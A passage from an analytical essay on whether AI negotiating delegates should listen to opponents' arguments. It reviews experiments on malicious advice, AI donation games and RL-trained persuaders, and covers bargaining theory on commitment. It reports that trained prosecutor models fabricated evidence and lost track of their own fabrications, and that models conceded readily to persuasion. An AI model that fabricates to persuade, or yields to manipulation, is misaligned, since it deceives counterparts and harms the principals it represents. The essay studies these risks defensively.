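Next, it moves λ only part of the way to that posterior, with a smaller step if the rating was close to zero:

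λ(new) = λ + α × |v| × (P − λ)

Robinson and colleagues set α to 0.5. Finally, the harness scores the model's own choice at τ, an estimate of how often the model succeeds without help. It scores the adviser's choice at λ(new) and takes the action with the higher score. An action that both recommend gets both scores.

Suppose a delegate choosing among four used machines would pick machine A by itself, and its own choices succeed 70% of the time. The adviser recommends machine C, which the delegate rates at −0.6. The likelihood of this recommendation is 0.2 if the adviser is benevolent and 0.8 if it is malicious, so the posterior probability that the adviser is benevolent is 0.2. λ becomes 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 × (0.2 − 0.5), or 0.41. Machine A scores 0.70 and machine C scores 0.41, so the delegate buys A.

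Suppose the delegate rates machine C at +0.6. The posterior is 0.8 and λ rises to 0.59, which is still below 0.70, so the delegate buys A despite rating C as a good choice. It would have to rate C at about 0.9 or higher to follow the advice. Even a perfect rating raises λ only to 0.75 after one message, so if a delegate succeeds more than 75% of the time alone, one recommendation will never be enough to make it switch.

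This explains most of what happened when Robinson and colleagues varied τ. The table averages their results for online commerce and code merging, where the agent makes only one decision. With no adviser, the models succeeded 67% of the time on these tasks.

| Setting | Success with malicious advice | Success with benevolent advice |
|---|---|---|
| No harness | 31% | 95% |
| τ = 0.2 | 0% | 100% |
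| τ = 0.5 | 57% | 97% |
| τ = the model's own success rate | 65% | 78% |
| τ = 0.8 | 67% | 69% |

The harness always follows the adviser at τ = 0.2, because one bad rating cannot push λ below 0.25, and never follows it at τ = 0.8. At τ = 0.5, it follows the adviser whenever the separate rating is positive, and the models did better with this rule than without the harness under both kinds of advice. The rule failed in web navigation, where success with benevolent advice dropped from 83% to 33%. The models rated almost every link on those dangerous sites poorly, including the right ones.

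Robinson and colleagues' main results use the model's own success rate for τ. Across all three tasks, the harness raised success by 36.4 points under malicious advice, to 67%, and lowered it by 17.2 points under benevolent advice, to 74%. Both rates are close to the 71% the models achieved with no adviser. A prompt warning that the advice might be manipulative raised success by 18.1 points under malicious advice and lowered it by 15.6 under benevolent advice. The warning used less computation than the harness but made almost no difference in code merging.

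The warning worked better than the harness in a further test with ten puzzles from Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes onto targets. The harness depends on the models' ratings of plans, and the models were worse at recognizing bad plans in Sokoban.

The harness would need two changes before a negotiating delegate could use it. It counts a bad recommendation as a sign of malice, so an honest adviser who makes a mistake loses as much trust as a hostile one. It also discards the adviser's reasons and evaluates only the recommended action. Discarding the reasons works when the agent can inspect the listings or the code itself. But a seller may hold inspection records that the delegate cannot get elsewhere, and a rating made without those records would miss good evidence as well as bad.

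### Who decides how much money changes hands

*AREG* (Sakhawat and Sadab, 2026) introduced a game that tests how well a model resists an opponent's requests for money. One agent holds $100 and should keep as much as it can, while another has up to ten turns to persuade it to hand some over. In 280 games among eight models, every model had a higher rating for resisting than for persuading. The two ratings were only weakly correlated (ρ = 0.33, p = 0.42), so a good persuader is not necessarily a good delegate.

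Sakhawat and Sadab also found that requesters who obtained money in three or more installments got 61% of the endowment on average, compared with 22% for those who obtained it in one. This doesn't prove that asking in small steps works better, because a holder willing to give three times is probably an easier target to begin with.

*Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues, 2026) used the same game to measure how much each side affects the outcome. Fifteen agents, including two the researchers trained to persuade, played 1,049 games in which every agent met every other in both roles. Requesters sought money for a cause and could appeal to emotion or logic, but were told not to threaten or deceive. Holders were told to prioritize keeping the money, but could donate if they thought it reasonable.

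The holder's identity explained 47% of the variance in the share transferred, compared with 2% for the requester's identity. Nearly all the rest was variation between games with the same two agents. Replacing the holder could change the average share transferred by up to 84 percentage points, compared with up to 25 for replacing the requester.

A few extreme agents account for much of this gap. Three holders gave away almost nothing, and the two agents trained to persuade gave away unusually large amounts. After Sadab and colleagues removed these five agents, the holder explained 22% of the variance and the requester 4%.

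Sadab and colleagues also changed what the requesters wrote by having them raise money for one identifiable person in half the games and for a group in a crisis in the other half. Requesters named an individual in 80% of their messages when raising money for one person and in 44% when raising it for a group. But holders gave almost the same share of the endowment in both cases, 19.8% for the person and 22.0% for the group.

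We can learn little about arguments from these results, because the requesters rarely used any. They described only 0.6% of their own moves as explicit logical argument and 35.5% as gratitude or building rapport. They also had no evidence to show and could not make binding promises. Sadab and colleagues warn that a more varied or optimized set of requesters could have more influence.

Another experiment suggests that a persuader's skill matters more when the target already holds an opinion. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), one model tried to argue another into changing its answers. The strongest and weakest persuaders differed by only 6.3 percentage points when the target had no opinion to defend. Changing an opinion the target already held depended on how good the arguments were, and stronger models argued better. A delegate with a clear mandate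 has a position to defend, so an opponent's skill might matter more to it than we would expect from the 2%.

### Training a holder to give or to refuse

In Sadab and colleagues' tournament, holders that refused the opening request tended to lose the least overall (ρ = −0.73). Some of this correlation is automatic, because money given on the first turn counts toward the total. But early concessions also predicted later ones. Holders whose first concession was $5 or less went on to give everything in 4% of games, compared with 80% for those that first gave between $25 and $50.

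One exception to the pattern was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which refused only 27% of opening requests but gave away just 11% of its money, because its first gifts were small.

Sakhawat and Sadab found earlier that asking for proof correlated positively with successful resistance (ρ = 0.38), while explicit refusals such as "no" had a weak negative correlation with it (ρ = −0.14). The later study defines refusal differently, which may explain why the two studies' results seem to conflict. Its refusal rate is the share of games in which the holder committed no money on the first turn, so a holder that asked for proof and gave nothing would count as refusing.

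Sadab and colleagues then tried to change how holders behaved by training Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 8,000 conversations in which the assistant persuades someone, for example to give to charity or live more healthily. The conversations contained almost no refusals. After training, the model gave away 84% of its money as a holder, up from 12%, and its average gift on the first turn rose from $4.71 to $29.78. A company that trains its agent to sell could therefore make it much worse at buying without noticing, because standard safety tests check whether a model refuses harmful requests, and a request for a donation is not harmful.

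Training could also have the opposite effect. Sadab and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, to imitate 842 replies by two Grok models from games in which the Grok models had kept all their money. Qwen3-4B gave away 95% of its money before the training and 1% afterward. They also trained a copy of Qwen3-4B to imitate successful requesters, and played the trained and untrained versions against each other.

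| Requester | Untrained holder gives | Trained holder gives |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 90.6% | 0.0% |
| Trained | 99.0% | 2.1% |

Sadab and colleagues trained the holder only once, and it faced only these two requesters, both versions of the model it was based on. They had also compared Qwen3-8B with and without persuasion training, but not with similar training that included refusals, so they cannot be certain that the missing refusals caused the change.

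The game also has a more basic limitation as a test of the discount. Sadab and colleagues stress that they told every holder to keep the money, so the differences between holders may partly reflect how strictly each one follows instructions. Since the holder gets nothing in return for a gift, it always scores best by refusing everything, whereas a delegate sent to buy a machine would not always do so.

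An agent that refuses to use what the other side says can lose a lot when both sides gain from a deal. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026), pairs of models bought resources from a shared supply for their own private projects. If together they asked for too much of any resource, neither earned anything that round. When their goals conflicted most, pairs earned 63% of the best possible joint reward if they could talk and 18% if they could not.

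### Poor evaluation, misplaced trust or a habit of conceding

A delegate may make a bad deal because it misjudged the deal, because it judged the deal correctly but deferred to the opponent, or because it tends to agree to what people ask. Each failure needs a different remedy, and the experiments give some evidence of all three.

In Robinson and colleagues' tasks with a single decision, malicious advice lowered success from 67% to 31%. Success was 57% with the harness at τ = 0.5, which follows advice only if the model rates the recommended action above zero without reading the adviser's message. These results suggest that poor evaluation accounts for roughly 10 of the 36 points lost, and reading the message for the other 26. Poor evaluation mattered more in code merging, where flaws are harder to see, than in online commerce. The 26-point loss fits Robinson and colleagues' explanation of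 misplaced trust, but the message could also have distorted how the model judged the options.

Models also give unverified claims too much weight. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026) tested how much sensitive information ten models would disclose to another party. An unproven written claim that the setting was confidential made them disclose more. All ten disclosed less when a technical check of that claim failed, but a successful check had mixed effects and made a few models disclose less. The models did not reliably give proof more weight than a bare assertion.

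Models seem more likely to evaluate evidence poorly when the relevant facts are scattered through a long text. The models in Wu and colleagues' study tracked motives better in short transcripts than in long ones. *WORTH Benchmark* (2026), a small pilot based on two detective-style stories, found that models tended to pick out striking grounds for suspicion and miss less noticeable evidence that cleared someone. A seller can exploit this by giving the delegate the whole file and drawing attention to the pages that best support the seller's case.

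There is also some evidence that models concede readily. O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperate to Compete*, had people and models play a conquest game in which players make private, non-binding deals. Models accepted the first proposal without a counteroffer in 68% of the deals they closed, compared with 56% for people, though the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.057). Instructing the models to bargain more aggressively raised their share of wins from 22% to 31%. But Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted first proposals 80% of the time and won about as often as people did, so agreeing readily is not always a weakness. Players in this game can also break a deal after accepting it.

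In Sadab and colleagues' tournament, holders wrote private notes before each reply. A holder was less likely to give money on turns when it noted that the message was an attempt at persuasion. But noticing the attempt did not always prevent giving. Claude Opus 4.6 identified such attempts in 21.5% of its turns, nearly as often as Grok 4, but gave away 30% of its money, while Grok 4 gave away 0.3%. Claude may have decided that the cause deserved a donation, which the instructions allowed.

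On current evidence, the main risk for a delegate that can inspect the options itself is trusting the other side too readily. It can reduce that risk by rating each option before reading any arguments for it. A delegate that mainly receives requests has little to evaluate, so its training matters more. Sadab and colleagues estimate that testing an agent on about twenty opening requests can predict fairly well how its losses will rank against those of other agents. Before trusting a delegate with money, a principal could run that test and another in which accepting is the right answer.

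### An opponent that optimizes against the delegate

None of these experiments tested an opponent that tries many arguments against one delegate and sends the best, which is the danger described in earlier sections. The YouTube sponsors wrote for human viewers, the malicious adviser sent the first message it wrote, and the requesters in the tournament did not rehearse.

After a single attempt at malicious advice, Robinson and colleagues' models failed about 57% of the tasks they would otherwise have solved. If every new message had the same independent chance of success, an opponent that could test five messages on a copy of the delegate would have a more than 98% chance of finding one that worked. The real figure would be lower, because attempts on the same task are unlikely to be independent.

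Researchers have been building more adaptive persuaders. *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (2025) found that no single persuasion strategy works best in every situation, and trained models to choose one that fits. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) uses simulated targets that each have a hidden reason for resisting, such as a strong prior belief or a dislike of pressure. The persuader has to work out that reason from the conversation.

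*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai et al., 2026) reports the closest test of an optimizing opponent. The researchers used records of 1,221 trials held between 1674 and 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. One model played the prosecutor and received a fixed list of evidence. Another played a juror and reported its probability of conviction after each of three exchanges. The researchers trained the prosecutor by reinforcement learning, rewarding it almost entirely for how far it raised that probability, and kept the juror model unchanged.

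Two untrained prosecutors raised a stubborn juror's probability from 0.10 to about 0.59 and 0.47 on average. After 100 rounds of training, both raised it to about 0.96 on trials they had not seen. The prosecutors were models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the juror was a newer model with 35 billion.

The prosecutors were supposed to argue only from the listed evidence, but they fabricated more as training progressed. Against the stubborn juror, fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. By the end of training, nearly every trial with that juror contained a fabrication, compared with 73% of trials with a neutral juror that started at 0.50. Skepticism without checking may therefore encourage an opponent to lie more. The increase in fabrication also carried over to a task in which a seller persuades a buyer to view a house.

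As training continued, the prosecutors became worse at recognizing their own fabrications when Wei and colleagues asked about them. A delegate therefore has to check an AI opponent's claims against a source, because even an opponent that answers honestly may not recognize its own fabrications.

Wei and colleagues tried to restrain the prosecutor, and found that the best compromise combined guidance on acceptable tactics, examples of honest persuasion and penalties for dishonest tactics. But a delegate's principal seldom controls how the opponent is trained, and the experiment did not try to make the juror more careful. The prosecutors also learned tactics in training that work on one juror across many trials, which is different from searching for the best argument in a single case.

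To test the discount directly, researchers could vary how much the opponent searches and tell the delegate the amount. They could repeat Farina and colleagues' experiment with models in place of students. To test the discount on arguments, they could have the opponent write one, ten or a hundred, try each on a copy of the delegate and send the one that changed the copy's belief most. The delegate would know how many the opponent wrote. Half of the claims would be true, so a delegate that rejected every claim would not get a perfect score.

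## When a delegate should refuse to hear arguments

A delegate that applies the discount badly might do better by ignoring its opponent's arguments. The principal could tell it to state its terms, consider offers and read nothing else. Decision theory gives a strong reason not to do this, but it depends on assumptions that an opponent can break.

### Why free information should not hurt

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a proof that an agent never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before deciding. In *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Torsell (2024) finds earlier versions of the idea in an unpublished note by the philosopher Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

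The $38,000 machine shows how the proof works. If the principal buys it, they gain $12,000 if it is sound and lose $28,000 if it is faulty. The table breaks down the average result of buying by the grade on one randomly drawn inspection record.

| Grade | Contribution if the delegate buys | Contribution if the delegate chooses after seeing the grade |
|---|---|---|
| A | +$1,300 | +$1,300 (buys) |
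| B | −$1,300 | $0 (refuses) |
| C | −$2,300 | $0 (refuses) |
| D | −$5,700 | $0 (refuses) |
| Total | −$8,000 | +$1,300 |

Without the record, the delegate has to make the same choice in every row, so it refuses and gains nothing. With the record, it can choose row by row. Let g(a, e) be the contribution of act a when the evidence turns out to be e. Then

Σ max g(a, e) ≥ max Σ g(a, e)

where each sum is over the possible evidence and each maximum is over the acts. The two sides are equal if the same act is best whatever the evidence turns out to be. Selection by the seller changes the numbers in the table but not the inequality, as long as the delegate knows the selection rule.

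According to Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge*, the proof assumes that the evidence is free and that looking at it doesn't change the thing the agent is deciding about. Skyrms illustrates a violation with a comedy scene in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check that it is. The proof also assumes that the agent is certain it will update correctly and then choose the best act. This assumption fails for a prisoner who expects a mind-altering worm to make him believe the opposite of whatever he observes, so he should prefer not to look.

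The proof also relies on a standard form of expected utility theory. The proof fails under evidential decision theory, which values an act partly for what the act would reveal about the world. Skyrms shows this with a variant of Newcomb's problem. A tester has put $1 million in a closed box only if she predicted that the subject would take that box and leave a visible $1,000 behind. If she offers a peek into the box, an evidential decision theorist will decline, because after peeking he would take both boxes whatever he saw, and taking both is evidence that the closed box is empty.

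Skyrms shows that Good's result still holds when an agent changes its mind just by thinking, as it might after hearing an argument with no new facts. The agent must trust its later beliefs, which means that if it supposes it will end up 98% sure of a claim, it considers the claim 98% likely on that supposition. The delegate that overlooks 2% of flawed arguments fails this condition if it mistakes an argument the seller picked from a hundred for the seller's first attempt, because it ends up 98% sure of conclusions that are true only 54% of the time.

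### Announcing a response in advance

Good's theorem is about a single agent and doesn't account for evidence that depends on how the agent will respond. Hart, Kremer and Perry (2015) prove in *Evidence Games* that, in a broad class of situations, a receiver of evidence, such as a delegate, gains nothing by committing in advance to a response in the hope of getting better evidence. This includes commitments to ignore certain kinds of evidence.

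In their example, a professor negotiates a salary with a dean. The dean wants to pay what the professor is worth, and the professor wants as much as possible. Half of professors have no evidence of their value and are worth 60 on average. A quarter have good news, such as an accepted paper, and are worth 90. The other quarter have bad news and are worth 30. Professors with good news show it and get 90. Those with bad news hide it, so the dean pays anyone who shows nothing 50, the average value of that group.

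Suppose the dean instead announces a salary for each kind of evidence. To get professors to reveal bad news, he would have to pay more for bad news than for no news, although professors with bad news are worth less. Moving the two salaries closer together would always improve that policy, so he would end up back at 50 for both. Ignoring all evidence and paying everyone 60 would give an average squared error of 450, compared with 150 when he responds to the evidence he sees.

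The result needs four conditions:

- The evidence is verifiable, and its holder can show all of it or pass for someone who has less.
- The holder wants the highest possible reward, whatever evidence it has.
- For any belief the receiver might hold, there is one reward it considers best, and it does worse the further it moves from that reward in either direction.
- The whole truth has a slight advantage. The holder tells it when hiding something would gain nothing, and there is a tiny chance that it tells the whole truth anyway.

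Hart and colleagues show what can happen without the second condition. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of professor, one with no news and worth 60, the other with bad news and worth 30. The one with bad news now wants a salary as close to 50 as possible, because a higher one would bring unwelcome duties. If the dean makes no announcement, both professors show nothing and get 45. If he commits to paying 30 for bad news and 70 for no news, both salaries are 20 away from 50, so the professor with bad news is willing to reveal it. The salary is then off by 10 for one professor instead of by 15 for both. The dean needs the commitment because, once he sees no evidence, he will want to pay 60.

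A delegate that names a price for a machine after seeing the seller's records fits the four conditions fairly well, so it has little to gain from announcing that it will ignore those records. The earlier rule of buying only if the machine was at least 0.90 likely to be sound did help the principal. But in that example the seller chose which test to run, whereas evidence games take the available evidence as given.

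### A wrong model of the selection

A delegate that is wrong about how the seller chose what to show still expects to gain by listening. If it believes that the seller drew a record at random, it expects to gain $1,300 per machine offered by looking at the record. If the seller in fact showed the best of ten records, the delegate will lose about $3,100 on average. The delegate can't detect this error from its own calculation, so the principal has to decide before the negotiation whether to trust the delegate's judgment.

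The delegate's errors cost its principal much more when the opponent searches for them. Suppose the delegate misjudges the effect of each argument on the machine's value by $5,000, too high half the time and too low the other half. A principal who tested it on a random sample of arguments would find its valuations right on average. But an opponent that can try arguments on a copy of the delegate will send only those the delegate overrates, and each one will add $5,000 too much to its valuation. The delegate can correct for this if it knows about the search, but not if the search finds a weakness it doesn't know it has.

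### Pressure on a delegate that can be moved

Refusing to hear arguments can have strategic value even for a delegate who would judge them correctly. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling 1956), a buyer values a house at $20,000 but would like to pay $16,000. Saying he will pay no more than that won't convince the seller. But if he sends an agent whose board has authorized only $16,000 and cannot meet again for months, and the seller knows this, the seller must accept that price or lose the sale. The buyer gains by giving up the ability to concede.

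Arguments can undo this advantage by releasing a negotiator from a commitment. In the tactic Schelling calls casuistry, one side shows a negotiator that they misunderstood their own commitment, or that a key word such as "productivity" has several meanings. The seller who tells a delegate that delivery doesn't count toward its $40,000 limit is using this tactic. If a delegate is willing to debate what its limit means, the limit isn't really fixed, even if its instructions describe it as fixed.

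Refusing to listen can also protect a negotiator from threats. Schelling notes that a racketeer cannot sell protection to a customer he can't find at home. A negotiator who can't receive messages also can't learn that the other side has committed first, so that news can't deter them from making their own commitment. They have to refuse before the opponent commits to a threat, and the opponent has to know about the refusal. Once the opponent has committed, ignoring the message only makes the opponent more likely to carry out the threat.

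A delegate that can change its mind also attracts more arguments. Suppose another round of arguing costs the seller $100 in staff time and has a 30% chance of raising the price by $2,000. The expected gain is $600, so the seller keeps arguing. If the chance were 3%, the expected gain would be $60 and the seller would stop. Schelling mentions a rule at Yale that prevented instructors from changing a course grade after recording it. A student who knew the rule had no reason to plead with or threaten the instructor.

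Organizations face the same problem internally. Milgrom (1988) argues in *Employment Contracts, Influence Activities and Efficient Organization Design* that when managers have discretion, employees waste time trying to influence them. Efficient organizations therefore limit managers' discretion, especially over decisions that matter a lot to employees but little to the organization.

A delegate should probably refuse to hear arguments on some subjects but listen to them on others. Schelling says his essay is about how two sides divide the gains from a deal, and leaves aside how they find a better deal. Price mostly determines how the gains are divided, since every dollar the principal saves is a dollar the seller loses. Whether the machine fits the principal's factory affects the size of those gains. A delegate can therefore refuse to discuss its price limit and still read everything about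 the machine's voltage.

The strategic argument is compatible with the result on evidence games because the informed side in those games decides only what to show. Schelling's seller also decides what price to accept, and the buyer refuses to listen in order to influence that decision.

A delegate can't get this advantage just by announcing that it will ignore arguments, because any delegate could say that. The seller has to see something harder to fake, such as written instructions that the delegate can't change. Without such proof, the seller will probably test the claim by arguing.

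### The cost of reading

Good's theorem assumes free evidence, but checking an argument takes time, computing power or an expert's fee. At $38,000, the best of four records is worth $640 to a delegate that interprets it correctly. If authenticating the record costs $700, the delegate should skip it.

If the file holds five or more records, even an A would not persuade the delegate to buy at that price, so a single record chosen by the seller has no value to it. The two sides of Good's inequality are then equal, and the delegate is better off not reading the record if reading takes any time or money.

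An opponent can deliberately raise the principal's checking costs, since its software can write a 200-page analysis in minutes. The delegate can respond with a page limit. The limit also makes weak arguments more revealing, because the opponent has reason to use the space for its best ones.

### A break-even rule

A simple rule combines the risk of manipulation with the benefit of honest input. Suppose the opponent's input is honest with probability p and manipulative otherwise. Compared with not listening, honest input improves the delegate's result by G and manipulation worsens it by L. Listening then changes the expected result by

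pG − (1 − p)L

so the delegate should listen if

p > L / (G + L)

If reading costs c, measured in the same units, the threshold rises to (L + c) / (G + L).

The earlier threshold of 0.57 for believing a dealer who might be an opportunist is an example of this rule.

For the language models that Robinson and colleagues tested, G averaged 19.9 percentage points and L averaged 40.6, so p would have to exceed 40.6 / (19.9 + 40.6), or about 0.67. By the same calculation, the threshold is more than 0.9 for web navigation, about 0.66 for online commerce and less than 0.5 for code merging.

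These figures illustrate the rule and are not estimates for negotiations. The adviser in the experiments was either wholly helpful or wholly hostile, but an opponent in a negotiation may be honest about the delivery date and misleading about the bearings, so p varies by topic. The experiments also counted only success or failure, whereas a delegate can make a slightly bad deal or a ruinous one.

An opponent can also raise the delegate's estimate of p by being honest in small deals, as the patient opportunist did. The principal should therefore estimate p separately for each decision, based partly on what the opponent has at stake in it.

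### Partial refusals

The break-even rule compares listening in the delegate's usual way with not listening at all. A different way of listening can reduce L without giving up all of G.

One option is to accept checkable facts and offers but drop everything written to persuade. The delegate might accept only a form with fields for the price, delivery date and warranty, plus attached inspection records. This removes flattery, urgency and clever interpretations of the service log, but it also removes good interpretations. If the two breakdowns in the log really stopped because the seller replaced the bearings, the seller cannot explain this on the form. A form that omits preferences can also slow the search for a better deal, just as management kept redesigning a pension plan because the union had not said that it wanted shorter hours. Adding a field for preferences, such as delivery in March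 or May, would reduce this delay.

The form doesn't stop the seller from choosing which records to attach, so the delegate still needs to discount them for selection. It can, however, ask for particular records and treat an empty field as evidence.

A second option is to have a separate evaluator judge the proposed action without seeing the argument for it, as in the harness built by Robinson and colleagues. In their two single-decision tasks, the models' results without the harness imply a threshold of about 0.56. The threshold fell to 0.25 when the harness followed advice that the evaluator rated above zero. The ratings also let the principal see afterward why the agent followed or rejected a recommendation.

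This design discards any evidence in the argument. It also depends on how well the evaluator can judge options by itself, which it did badly in web navigation. In a negotiation, the delegate could extract the checkable facts from the seller's message and pass only those to the evaluator. The extracting model would then be exposed to persuasion instead of the evaluator, so it should take no part in the decision.

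The delegate could also refer unfamiliar arguments to the principal, especially when they concern the mandate. If the seller says a $43,000 model would save $6,000 a year in electricity, the principal may well want to reconsider a $40,000 limit it set without knowing this.

Referral takes the principal's time and can delay the deal. The principal may be no better than the delegate at spotting a flaw, and it hears about the argument in isolation, perhaps summarized by a delegate that is already convinced. Referral also weakens a commitment on price. Schelling points out that if a buyer commits by making a bet with a third party, the seller can look for that third party and negotiate a release. A seller who knows that a good enough argument will reach the principal has reason to keep producing arguments. The principal can limit this by accepting referrals about the product and its own needs,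 but not mere requests for a higher price.

### When both sides refuse

If refusing to listen is an advantage, the opponent can refuse too. Schelling imagines two people who bargain by letter and can each sign a binding final offer. If both sign before the other's letter arrives and their offers are incompatible, there is no sale, even though both would have preferred a sale.

Suppose a machine is worth $40,000 to the principal and $30,000 to the seller, and both sides know this. If both stay flexible, they agree on $35,000. The delegate could instead commit to paying no more than $32,000, and the seller could commit to accepting no less than $38,000.

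| | Seller stays flexible | Seller commits |
|---|---|---|
| Delegate stays flexible | Each gains $5,000 | Principal gains $2,000, seller $8,000 |
| Delegate commits | Principal gains $8,000, seller $2,000 | No deal |

If the two sides choose without seeing each other's choice, the delegate does better by committing whenever the chance that the seller has committed is below 60%. The same is true for the seller. In the symmetric equilibrium, each side commits 60% of the time, so both commit and the deal fails 36% of the time. Each side then gains $3,200 on average, compared with $5,000 if neither could commit.

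Kokotajlo, in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that agents can end up racing to make commitments. An agent that responds only to consequences will give in to commitments it has learned about, so each agent wants to commit before it learns about the other's commitments. That pushes agents to commit while they still know very little. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each resolve to punish anyone who bullies them, but one counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other counts any demand above the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet years later, they go to war.

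The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions are standard proposals for a fair split. The Nash solution maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. In a simple sale between two parties who care only about money, both pick the midpoint. But suppose there is $10,000 to divide and a price cap prevents the seller from gaining more than $6,000. The Nash solution still gives each side $5,000, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the seller $3,750 and the principal $6,250. If each side has committed to the solution that favors it, they reach no deal, even though each could defend its position as fair.

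Kokotajlo is unsure how serious the problem will be. Reputation discourages bullying in most ordinary dealings, and a purchasing agent that loses a deal on one machine can usually buy another. The danger is greater when the two sides have no alternative to each other, or when they can hurt each other if talks fail.

In June 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, published a more general model in DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining*. Two AI agents have time before they bargain to make commitments, prepare, or open and close the channels through which they learn about each other's commitments. One agent, Alice, might close her channel until she can commit to a sophisticated policy, to show the other agent, Bob, that an early demand from him can't influence her. DiGiovanni notes that this is risky because Bob might do the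 same. If they lock in incompatible demands, each takes its outside option, which may be conflict.

The model assumes that commitments are fully credible and that neither agent has private information. It also leaves out reputation, since only two agents interact at a time. The agents may be wrong about each other and need not reach an equilibrium, so the model allows for disasters that neither side expected. The 36% failure rate above comes from an equilibrium, and agents that misjudge each other could fail more often.

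An agent can keep some of the benefit of a commitment at less risk by making the commitment conditional. DiGiovanni's agents, for example, can demand a certain share but follow an agreed renegotiation procedure if that demand is incompatible with the other side's policy. Such an agent needs some information from the other side, but it doesn't have to listen to the other side's arguments.

Commitments can also be useful even if they seldom bind. Tatur's *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments* begins with Greece's 2015 negotiations with its creditors. In May the prime minister, Alexis Tsipras, declared there was no chance his government would back down on pensions and labor rules. In July he signed a preliminary agreement that crossed almost all of his "red lines" in return for an €86 billion rescue.

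In Tatur's basic model, each side announces a price and tries to commit to it. Each attempt has only a small probability of working, and the other side can't see whether it has. The two sides open slightly apart and almost always compromise. As the probabilities shrink, the price approaches the Nash solution, weighted toward the side whose commitments are more likely to bind. The machine is worth $40,000 to the delegate's side and $30,000 to the seller, so two equally skilled, risk-neutral negotiators would settle near $35,000 if their commitments were equally likely to bind. If the delegate's commitments bind 3% of the time and the seller's 1%, the price falls to about $32,500. The deal fails only when both commitments bind, which happens 3 times in 10,000.

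A delegate may therefore get much of the strategic benefit without being completely unmovable, though in other models agreement can be delayed. In Dutta's *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, where commitment comes from the cost of conceding, familiar bargainers agree immediately, but agreement takes time in some equilibria.

### Warnings and conditional disclosure

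A delegate that hears no arguments will also miss true warnings. A seller might point out that the machine needs a three-phase power supply, which the principal's factory lacks, or that the delegate has typed $380,000 where it meant $38,000. Such messages deserve the most trust because they cost the seller a sale or a windfall.

One answer is to set up a separate channel for warnings, which can make the delegate more cautious but never less. After a warning, the delegate may pause, check a fact or ask the principal, but it may not raise its offer or relax a requirement. A seller who writes "warning: the price goes up on Monday" therefore gains nothing from this channel. The rule also stops the delegate from acting on true corrections that should make it more willing to buy. For example, if it has misread a sound machine's test report, it will turn down a good deal. Anyone who wants to stop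 the sale, such as a rival dealer, can send false warnings, so the delegate should check who sent them.

Refusal can also cause conflict by leaving each side ignorant of facts that would have led to a deal. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, give an example of two countries dividing a territory. The first doesn't know whether the second has a strong army. If it thinks this is unlikely enough, it makes a low offer, which a strong country will fight rather than accept. The second country could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but they would also find weak points in its defenses, which the first could exploit in a sneak attack. So the second country keeps the inspectors out, and the two fight a war that both would have preferred to avoid.

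DiGiovanni and Clifton propose that each side commit to a program that discloses its information only if the other side's program will also disclose and then carry out an agreed deal. The second country could then admit the inspectors, because the first country's program would rule out the sneak attack. They prove that any efficient outcome can be an equilibrium with such programs, as long as each side does at least as well as it would if the other punished it for refusing to cooperate.

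The programs must avoid an endless loop in which each waits to see what the other will do. DiGiovanni and Clifton have each program cooperate unconditionally with a small probability, which eventually ends the chain of simulations. They also suggest putting copies of the two agents in a secure box, where the copies can read each other's code but can send out only what their commitments allow.

Rather than refuse all arguments, a delegate could agree to read the seller's analysis if the seller's software verifiably disclosed every draft it had written and every inspection record in the file. The seller's software could in turn require a guarantee that the delegate would not pass those records to competitors. The delegate would then know what material the software had to choose from and could discount the analysis by the right amount.

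DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that neither today's AI systems nor human institutions are transparent enough for this. An agent would have to show that the code it shared is the code that controls it, and agents from different developers may be unable to understand each other's commitments. The theorem also shows only that good outcomes are possible in equilibrium, so the two sides still have to settle on one, and they may disagree about which is fair.

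A buyer and a seller can get part of the same benefit now by hiring an engineer they both trust. The engineer reads the entire file under a confidentiality agreement and reports only whether the machine meets a standard the two sides chose beforehand. The delegate learns what it needs without hearing the seller's case, and the seller doesn't have to show the buyer its records.
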